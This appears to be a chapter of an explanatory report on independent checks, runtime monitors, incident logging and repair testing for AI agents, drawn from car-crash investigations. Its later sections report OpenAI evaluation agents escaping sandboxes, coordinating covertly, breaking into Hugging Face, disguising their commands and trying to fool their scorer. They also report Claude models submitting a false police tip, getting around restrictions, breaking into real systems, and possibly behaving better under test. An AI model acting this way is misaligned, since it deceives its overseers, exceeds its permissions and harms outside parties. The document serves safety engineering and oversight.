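Undoing an action helps only once somebody knows it was wrong, but an independent check can examine an action before it takes effect. The check is independent only if it doesn't share data, a model or assumptions with the system it monitors. Uber's test car came from the factory with such a check, but Uber switched it off.

### Volvo's emergency braking in the Tempe car

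Volvo had equipped the car with City Safety, a system with its own radar and camera that warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. City Safety was on when a person drove the car, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's automated driving system took over.

Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two reasons for this. The companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals from the other. The car's brakes also had no rule for choosing between the two systems if both sent commands.

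After the crash, Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done in 20 versions of the pedestrian's path, varying her walking speed and crossing angle. City Safety detected her at 50 metres, sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 versions the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph, compared with 39 mph in the real crash.

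The simulation assumed that the operator did nothing, but the warning might have made her look up. Full braking as late as 1.1 seconds before impact could have stopped the car, so she would have had about 1.4 seconds to react.

These results do not mean that City Safety had an 85 percent chance of preventing the crash, because Volvo chose the 20 versions, assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had the pedestrian walk in a straight line at a steady pace. City Safety also handled pedestrians only at car speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was doing about 43.5 mph when the simulated braking began. In the three versions that ended in a collision, the simulated braking cut the car's speed by more than 33 mph, but City Safety's stated maximum reduction was 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, so real impacts might have been faster than the simulated ones. Even a much weaker performance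 would still have been better than that of Uber's software, which never braked hard.

Nine months after the crash, Uber resumed testing with City Safety switched on. Running it alongside Uber's own system had posed two real problems, which Uber addressed by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on a rule for which system takes priority when both try to brake. The NTSB criticised Uber for disabling City Safety without replacing everything it did.

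An agent's developer can run into the same two problems. If a reviewing model and the agent share one usage quota, the reviewer may stop responding when the agent is busiest. The scaffold then needs a rule for unchecked calls, and it should hold any that would be hard to undo. Deciding which system takes priority is easier for an agent than for a car, because blocking a tool call usually changes nothing, while sudden braking can cause a crash. The check can therefore normally override the agent.

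### A simple controller that can take over

City Safety resembles the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. In Simplex, a simple controller stands by to replace a complex one. A switch lets the complex controller run as long as the simple one could still take over and keep the system safe. Engineers have to verify only the switch and the simple controller. They call this general approach runtime assurance.

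In a car, the complex controller could be a neural network and the simple one could be a program that only brakes. Suppose the switch checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead ten times a second. At 44 mph the car needs about 21 metres to stop at 0.92 g, and it covers another 2 metres between checks. The switch must therefore hand control to the braking program when an obstacle is about 23 metres away. An engineer can prove that this rule prevents a collision with a stationary obstacle, however badly the network drives, as long as the sensor measures the distance correctly and the brakes deliver 0.92 g. The rule for a person walking into the lane from the side is more complicated, but it can still use only positions and speeds.

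The proof requires a measurable definition of danger and a response that is safe whenever the switch might use it. A car has both, at least for collisions ahead, but an agent doing open-ended work has neither for the task as a whole. No instrument measures whether an email will embarrass its sender, and stopping can itself do damage, as in the half-finished database migration.

A proof is possible for narrower limits, such as a $500 daily cap on an agent's spending. The switch adds each proposed payment to the day's total and refuses any payment that would exceed the cap. Refusing a payment never raises the total, so the agent can't overspend as long as every payment passes through the switch. The switch would still allow a $400 payment to the wrong person if the total stayed within the cap.

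Software can generate some of these monitors through runtime verification. A developer writes a required property in formal logic, and the software turns it into a monitor whose verdicts are provably correct for that property. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) recommends the method for AI systems with opaque internals because the monitor needs to observe only what the system does.

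### Rules that intercept an action

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules that control an agent. Each rule has a trigger, predicates (yes-or-no conditions) and an enforcement. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the predicate is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. The software can apply rules before an action, after its result comes back and when the agent finishes.

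To test the rules, the researchers gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused many of them. In two categories, the programs it wrote did not contain the requested flaw. In the other categories, it tried to run 364 programs, and the rules flagged 333, or 91 percent. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm, so about one alarm in six was false. The rules did worst on side-channel flaws, flagging only 3 of 25 programs. These flaws leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing.

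The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the 91 percent applies to hazards someone had already identified. The test included no ordinary programming work, so it didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt such work.

A second test, with a simulated household robot, did include safe tasks. Without rules, the robot carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With 12 rules it carried out none, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 59 to 54 percent. One rule, which let the robot pour liquid only onto approved objects, prevented 96 hazards. In a third test, rules kept self-driving software within traffic law in all eight scenarios.

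The checks themselves took 1 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for an average run. Asking a user or a model for a second opinion takes longer.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write the rules. Its rules stopped 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, 96 percent of the cases they stopped were hazardous, but they caught only 71 percent of the hazards. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files that had appeared in the model's examples. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring, which would prevent the robot from watering houseplants. One driving rule made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, which could cause a rear-end collision.

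How well a predicate works depends on what it examines. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the agent's code for a command such as "rm", but a program can delete a folder in many other ways. A permission setting on the server covers all of them because it applies to the deletion itself.

A predicate can also repeat the agent's mistake. Suppose a rule requires confirmation before the agent erases a live database. If the predicate and the agent both rely on a configuration file that wrongly labels the database as a test copy, both will be wrong. A predicate that checks whether any customer has connected to the server in the past hour could catch the error because it uses different evidence.

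### Predicting a violation

A rule that acts only when an agent is about to do harm may act too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, first called Pro2Guard, that estimates the danger several steps ahead. A developer chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, and each combination of answers is one state. The software records many runs of the agent, counts how often one state follows another, and turns the counts into probabilities. During a new run, it calculates the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if this chance is below a threshold.

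Suppose an agent is cleaning up a server and has not confirmed that a backup exists. In 100 recorded visits to this state, the agent's next step was to confirm the backup 70 times, to go on looking 20 times and to delete the data anyway 10 times. If *x* is the chance that it eventually deletes data without a backup, then:

x = 0.10 + 0.20x

This gives *x* = 0.125, so the chance of staying safe is 87.5 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the monitor would intervene before the agent proposed any deletion.

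Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method on a household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the robot or added a warning to the model's prompt.

| Response | Respond when the chance of staying safe is below | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
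| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the robot at 90 percent was better on both measures than stopping it at 50 percent. The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but it also prevented most of the useful work.

The headline figure for driving software, a warning up to 38.7 seconds before a violation, is less encouraging than it looks because it comes from a threshold of 70 percent, at which the false-alarm rate on safe runs was 100 percent. Lowering the threshold to 50 percent reduced that rate to 75 percent, and only the 30 percent threshold produced no false alarms. At 30 percent, the warning came 6 to 16 seconds before the violation in four of the seven scenarios and less than a second before it in the other three, including one of the two collisions.

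A threshold of 30 percent means waiting until a violation is more than 70 percent likely. By the cost rule for alarms, that makes sense only if a false alarm is more than twice as bad as a violation. The estimates are evidently far too pessimistic for ordinary driving, so a designer would have to rescale them before using the rule.

The robot monitor added less than 50 milliseconds per decision when the software had calculated the probabilities in advance, and the driving monitor added about 100 milliseconds. But each added condition doubles the number of possible states, so five conditions give 32 states and 20 give more than a million. Each state needs enough recorded runs. The researchers used 30 runs per task, although their analysis requires at least 530 for the robot's full statistical guarantee.

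The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current state. If the conditions that describe this state leave out that the user forbade deletions an hour ago, the monitor can't take the ban into account, just as Uber's software couldn't use the pedestrian's earlier path after discarding it. The probabilities apply to the agent that produced the recorded runs, so a developer who changes the model has to record new runs.

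### Rules about the order of events

Some rules connect actions that may be hundreds of steps apart, such as not shipping a product until the customer has paid. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, divide the job of monitoring these rules between a language model and a short program. The model labels the events in each step, such as "paid" or "shipped". The program compares the labels with a rule written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

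(not shipped) until paid

After each step, the program rewrites the rule as whatever still has to be true. If the customer has neither paid nor received a shipment, the rule stays the same. A payment satisfies it, and a shipment without a payment violates it. The program stores the remaining rule outside the agent's context, so compaction cannot remove it.

The developer has to write the rule so that a monitor can detect a violation. A monitor can never report a violation of "Every invoice must eventually be paid," because the payment could still arrive later, so the rule needs a deadline.

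Tests of the method used records of agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked in a text game and did simulated science experiments. The comparison was with language models that read a whole record and looked for violations directly. A small model that only labelled events, combined with the program, found violations more accurately than much larger models working alone. Giving the large models a perfect list of events did not reliably help, so their main difficulty was following the rule over time.

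In a separate test with artificial records, smaller models began to make mistakes when two relevant events were about ten steps apart. Frontier models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps for a simple rule but were less accurate when the rule allowed many possible sequences.

The comparison favours the new method in one respect. The correct answers came from running the method's own program on perfect labels, so the test could reveal labelling errors but not a badly written rule. The proof that the program's verdicts are correct also assumes perfect labels. For example, if the model mislabels a promise to pay as a payment, the program will approve the shipment.

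Alamdari and colleagues also built a version that intervenes. It uses the agent's model to generate possible next steps, estimates the chance of a violation within three steps, and responds if the chance is too high. It can choose the best of five alternative actions, remind the agent of the remaining rule, or hand the next step to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. Violations fell in all three environments without a significant loss of task performance. At least one response helped for each model and environment, but not always the same one, so a developer has to test them. Generating the extra steps also takes much more computing than checking a fixed rule.

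A person still has to decide what counts as unsafe, whichever of these methods a developer uses. The AgentSpec researchers wrote complete rules, and the ProbGuard researchers wrote 200 to 250 lines of code for each setting to define its states. Alamdari and colleagues translated most of their rules into logic by hand, although software converted the truck rules. If nobody thinks of a hazard, none of these monitors will check for it. Uber's engineers did not include crossing midblock among a pedestrian's possible goals, and a rule written from the same list would have omitted it too.

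### How shared blind spots weaken a second check

Suppose two checks each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and an action goes ahead only if both allow it. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect the pair to miss 1 percent. That is correct only if the misses are independent. In general, if each check misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss with probability:

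m² + ρm(1 − m)

| Correlation between the misses | Both checks miss | Harmful actions that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (they miss the same cases) | 10% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second check stops only 45 of the 100 harmful actions that the first one misses, and at a correlation of 1 it stops none.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a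 question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

These percentages cannot go into the formula, because they describe which wrong answer two models choose once both are wrong. The formula needs to know how much more often both are wrong together than chance would predict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) comes closer. It finds that a panel of nine language models judging other models' output carries only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) gives the formula that connects this number to the average correlation *φ* between the errors of *k* judges:

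effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and 2.2 effective votes, *φ* is about 0.39. If two monitors each missed 10 percent and their misses were correlated to that degree, they would jointly miss 4.5 percent. This is only a rough guide for agents, since the judges were evaluating text and their errors included false alarms as well as misses. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.39 would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

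Buying the second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that, after controlling for accuracy and other features, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points on the two leaderboards. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also found shared errors within and between six model families.

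### Choosing a second check

A weak second check that uses different evidence can be more useful than a strong one that tends to miss the same actions as the first. Suppose the first check misses 10 percent of harmful actions. If the second check is a model that also misses 10 percent, and the two checks' misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 percent of harmful actions. If it is a crude rule that misses 30 percent, but independently of the first check, both will miss only 3 percent.

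A check that uses different evidence helps only if it acts on that evidence. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the classifier's misses and the human testers' misses were almost uncorrelated (about 0.09), but the testers refused too few commands for this to help.

How a scaffold combines the verdicts also matters. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent. A monitor can instead block an action if any check flags it. But if two independent checks each wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless calls, together they flag almost 4 percent, or about 400 false alarms per 10,000 harmless calls instead of 200.

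*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of monitors that approve payments, in which combining their verdicts by counting independent sources of evidence worked better than counting votes. Every method that reliably fooled the monitors worked through a source they shared. At the same level of safety, counting independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4 percent. Three models that read the same forged invoice should therefore count as one approval, and a matching order in the company's own records as a second.

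Checking the evidence takes more work than asking another model, so a scaffold may need to reserve it for certain cases. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking the evidence when a panel of models accepts a type of claim on which the models tend to miss the same errors. For an agent, the obvious candidates are irreversible actions.

A developer can estimate a second check's value by collecting harmful actions that the first check allowed and counting how many the second one stops. Where possible, these should be the agent's own mistakes, since a check may do well on artificial examples and still allow the errors this agent tends to make. The developer also needs to repeat the count, because an agent, unlike a pedestrian detector, may change its behaviour in response to monitoring.

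## Recording incidents, investigating them and testing the repair

A developer can count the harmful actions that a check allowed only if something recorded them. When a Ford in hands-free mode hit a stopped Honda in San Antonio, the Ford failed to store its most useful record.

### What the Fords left out

Three modules in the car should have saved data about the crash. The airbag module saved the car's speed, steering and braking for the last 5 seconds, and the driver monitoring module saved where the driver was looking. The BlueCruise module should have saved what each sensor detected ahead, how confident the system was, whether it judged the Honda to be moving, and images of the road. According to the NTSB, it saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might have stopped it from doing so. Federal rules cover what the airbag module records but do not require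 carmakers to record data about driver assistance.

This gap leaves open why the San Antonio car did not request emergency braking. The airbag module recorded that emergency braking was on, so the driver had not switched it off, and that the car did not request it. The sensors may have missed the Honda, detected it with too little confidence, or detected it by radar alone and then filtered it out. Each of these faults would need a different repair. The Philadelphia car's module did store its data, which is the only reason anyone knows that the car's detection confidence for the vehicle ahead was 0.

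Ford also receives some data from its cars wirelessly. One program covered about ten minutes of the San Antonio trip, but its data ended five and a half minutes before the crash. A second program sends a few values whenever the driver monitoring status changes, and it is the only source for the two alerts the driver received in the last half-minute. About two weeks later, the driver told Ford that he did not recall any alerts and that he had definitely been paying attention. Investigators could check his memory of the alerts only because Ford had randomly picked his car as one of a limited number in the second program.

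Neither program transmits a direct sign of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, from investigators. The reporting period in NHTSA's standing order starts only when a company learns of a crash, so a carmaker breaks no rule by not reporting crashes it cannot detect. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on these crashes is probably incomplete.

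### What to record

In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need from automated vehicles. It has since closed that request, judging the department's response unacceptable. In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require that new cars capable of partial automation record at least four kinds of data and automatically notify the manufacturer of a serious crash.

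| What the NTSB wants | What it would settle | Equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| System availability | Whether the automation could operate at the time | Which tools, permissions and monitors the agent had at each step |
| Engagement and activation denial | When a system came on, and when it refused to | When someone switched a monitor or automatic approval on or off, and which calls the monitor blocked |
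| Driver alerts | Whether the car warned the driver, and when | Every alarm and approval prompt, with the time, the exact text on the screen and the person's answer |
| System faults | Whether a safety system had failed | Every error or timeout in a monitor, and every call that went ahead unchecked |
| Automatic crash notice | How soon the manufacturer knows | An immediate message to the developer when an agent reaches a system outside its permitted list |

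The NTSB's minimum list omits what the sensors detected and with what confidence, although that was the most revealing data from Philadelphia. The equivalent for an agent is the monitor's score for every tool call, and the log should include it even when it is too low to raise an alarm. If the log holds only alarms, investigators can't tell whether a harmful call the monitor missed scored just below the threshold or far below it. Lowering the threshold would help only in the first case. The log should also include the versions of the model and the monitor, because investigators have to run the same ones.

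Where the log is stored also matters. If Ford is right about the power loss, the crash destroyed the record of what caused it. A scaffold can avoid this by writing each entry to a separate server before running the tool call, using an account that can add entries but not change them. But a complete log will contain customers' data and sometimes passwords, so the developer has to restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

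### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were supposed to isolate them from each other and from the internet. The agents got out, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives enough dates to build a timeline like the one investigators built for the Tempe crash.

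| Date | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about network activity | Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4 to 6 | Heavy agent traffic brought down an internal server | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server, shut it down and blocked the routes they had used |
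| July 7 and 8 | Agents found new routes to communicate and reach the internet | OpenAI had restarted its evaluations on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 and 20 | A security tool raised another alert | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |

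OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, two days after the last alert but about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

The most important row is June 27, two weeks before the break-in. The monitor fired, and the responders correctly worked out which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were using the server to communicate. People received the alarm but decided that it did not justify stopping, whereas in Tempe the car did not pass its alarm to the operator. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not then know about the message board or understand why it mattered. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several such warnings. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

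OpenAI also let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one for the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

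The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. On the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI supplied a broader set after they pointed out that this selection was incomplete. To check the new set, they took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Any investigator who depends on a company for records could use this check, since it compares records of the same events from two different systems.

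The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool calls that disguised the command the agent really ran. Every case that the investigators found was small and easy to spot. They found no sign that an agent had edited a log afterwards, but could not rule it out. Crash investigators do not normally have to consider this possibility, because a car has no reason to alter its own data. It gives developers of agents a strong reason to keep the log where the agent cannot reach it.

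### What the agents were trying to do

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding or stealing the solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had already worked out how to produce a correct-looking answer, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to check how they had obtained it.

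These explanations call for different repairs. Moving the solutions out of reach would stop agents from stealing them, but an agent with an impossible task would still gain from fooling the scorer. Removing the impossible tasks would help under either explanation, but it would be a large change, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. The training also needs attention. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded agents in training for exploiting their environment.

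The METR account is the better evidence on motive because it rests on the agents' reasoning at the time. Its serious weakness is that many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on other agents to read them. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the attackers. The analysing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand and say that they probably missed some errors. A second model from another developer might have caught some of these, though models tend to share mistakes.

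The terms of access also made the investigators less than fully independent. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 of free computing and could remove any non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or its planned repairs, so no outsider has reported on why the June alert failed to stop the evaluation.

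One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, called for investigators to have access and editorial independence like the NTSB's, by law if necessary. The NTSB's powers are stronger, but they have limits. In the San Antonio case, it repeatedly subpoenaed Google for records of the driver's second phone number but had received nothing when it published its report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

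### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's October investigation was internal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models on real websites: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach protected data, and evading limits on the model's own web tool. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. It notified the government agencies involved but did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. Withholding the names was reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's judgment.

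In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

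Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in their records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the police criticised a two-month delay, but July 18 to October 7 is 81 days, or nearly three months.

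Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. This term describes the behavior more than it explains it, since it leaves open why the model persists. It also does not fit the false tip well, because nothing was stopping the model from completing its task.

A more serious set of incidents shows how hard it can be to find a failure even in complete records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking evaluations and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but it had mistakenly been given an open internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a group of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering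 records for METR, an outside organization, before METR had read any of them. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe. This result is reassuring about the size of the problem, but four cases are a weak test of the scan. A scan that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time (0.5⁴), and the known incidents may have been easier to find than unknown ones.

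Ford did not have the data, while OpenAI and Anthropic had most of the equivalent data but took weeks or months to notice what it contained. The NTSB's advice on recording therefore applies to agents too, but an agent's developer also needs a way to search the records quickly.

### Who has to be told

Few laws yet require a developer to report what an agent did. Several cover part of the ground.

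- **California.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition concerns physical harm or catastrophe. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify under that part, but a false tip that went to a spam folder would not.
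- **New York.** A similar law, the RAISE Act, has a 72-hour deadline and is due to take effect in January 2027.
- **European Union.** The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Next Web warns that this may not reach the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, presumably because the duty applies to models that a company has put on the market. The Act also requires automatic logs for systems used in high-risk areas such as hiring. That duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone it to as late as December 2027.
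- **Data protection.** Europe's general privacy law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data that puts people at risk, whether a person or an agent caused it.

None of these laws would normally require a company to report that an agent had wiped the company's own source code. Like NHTSA's standing order, they also tend to count the reporting deadline from when the company discovers the incident, so they give a developer little incentive to look for incidents.

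A duty to report also does not guarantee a clear report. The day after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the company's staff met regulators and played them a video of the crash. According to the law firm Cruise later hired, the staff meant the video to show what had happened without their explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings, and the staff did not say that the car had dragged her. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

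Whoever reports an agent's failure can avoid Cruise's mistake by stating in the first sentence the worst thing the agent did and attaching the log as support. Sending a regulator 1,300 transcripts without that sentence would repeat the mistake on a larger scale.

### Three repairs and what they proved

Uber tested its repair on the crash that had prompted it. The company ran its September 2018 software in a simulation using the data recorded in Tempe. The new version detected the pedestrian about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and avoided the crash. The old software had detected her earlier, at 5.6 seconds, but the new version did better because it classified her as a pedestrian and predicted her path.

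This test was necessary because a repair must at least handle the original case. But engineers who know every detail of a crash are very likely to build software that handles it. A single simulated success does not show how the software would respond to a pedestrian with a pushchair, or how often it would brake when no one is there. The recordings also came from a car that kept going. Once the simulated car slows down, its sensors would register something different from what the real car recorded, and the simulation has to generate the missing data.

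Waymo's repair had a harder test on public roads, where more of its cars passed school buses after the December 2025 recall. They included the one in Austin on January 12, 2026, that got a wrong answer from a remote assistant. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked.

The new software may have done what Waymo designed it to do. If it corrected the car's own decision to set off, but the assistant's answer could still override that decision, cars would continue to pass buses. OpenAI had the same difficulty in July, when it blocked the routes its agents had used and they found others within two days. A developer should therefore check that the faulty part now works and also count the incidents the repair is supposed to prevent, such as buses passed or files wrongly deleted.

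In the third case, the test was too easy. US safety ratings tested automatic emergency braking against a stopped car at 25 mph. The two Fords were going about three times as fast, so they needed eight to nine times as much room to stop, and their sensors had to identify the obstacle from that much farther away. A car could pass the test without giving any useful protection on a motorway. Even the new federal standard's 62 mph is slower than either Ford was going.

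### Testing an agent's monitor

Anthropic's main repair, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, is a monitoring classifier that checks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October report, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". To decide when a monitor is reliable enough, a developer can test it in four stages, each of which covers a weakness of the one before.

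1. **Replay logged runs.** Run the monitor over recorded sessions, including past incidents and a much larger number of ordinary ones, and count both misses and false alarms. OpenAI did part of this when it ran its automated reviewer on some of the Hugging Face transcripts and found that it would have flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have passed too. A replay is also accurate only up to the first point at which the monitor would have stepped in, because nobody knows what the agent would have done next.

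2. **Plant hazards.** Give the agent tasks in a sandbox that contain a trap, such as a live database with a misleading name, and see whether the monitor stops it. This reveals what the agent does after a block, including whether it looks for another way. Some of the traps should involve false entries in the log, since OpenAI's agents produced those. The test should also include the people. If a planted alarm arrives at 3 a.m., the developer should measure how long it takes someone to stop the agent, and whether that person has the authority to do it. A drill like this might have exposed OpenAI's problem before June 27.

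3. **Run it silently.** Connect the monitor to real work and have it record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Existing protections stay on. This gives the false-alarm rate on the work that users actually do, which artificial tasks seldom reproduce. It says much less about misses, because somebody has to find harmful calls that the monitor did not flag.

4. **Hold some conditions back.** Before building the repair, set aside whole categories of task, tool and incident, and use them only for the final test. Setting aside random sessions is not enough. If 40 sessions came from one faulty task, 30 of them will teach the developer how to pass the other 10. The held-out set should include the longest sessions and widest permissions that the agent will have in real use, so that the test does not become another 25 mph test.

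The developer can then switch the monitor on for a small share of sessions and gradually extend it to more while continuing to count. When the model changes, the monitor goes back to the first stage, because its coverage may have changed.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the monitor stops the agent in all 300 planted-hazard trials. Its true failure rate need not be zero. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

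(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The developer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. This bound comes from the rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of clean trials. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
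| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true failure rate were 1 percent or more, a test of 300 trials would produce no failures at most about 5 percent of the time. The rule applies only when there are no failures. With one failure in 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent, and the developer would need about 475 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring it back down to 1 percent.

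The calculation depends on several assumptions, and tests of agents can easily break them.

The trials have to be independent. Running ten traps 30 times each gives 300 results, but if the monitor fails mainly on certain kinds of trap, the test has sampled only ten traps. In the worst case, the bound is nearer 30 percent (3 ÷ 10) than 1 percent (3 ÷ 300).

The trials also have to resemble real use. By the rule of three, the inbox agent's 100 clean sessions before compaction put its rate of wrongful deletion below 3 percent, but that estimate applied only to short sessions. After compaction, the rate was 30 percent. Trials would also fail to resemble real use if a model recognised the test and behaved better in it, and that would be harder to notice.

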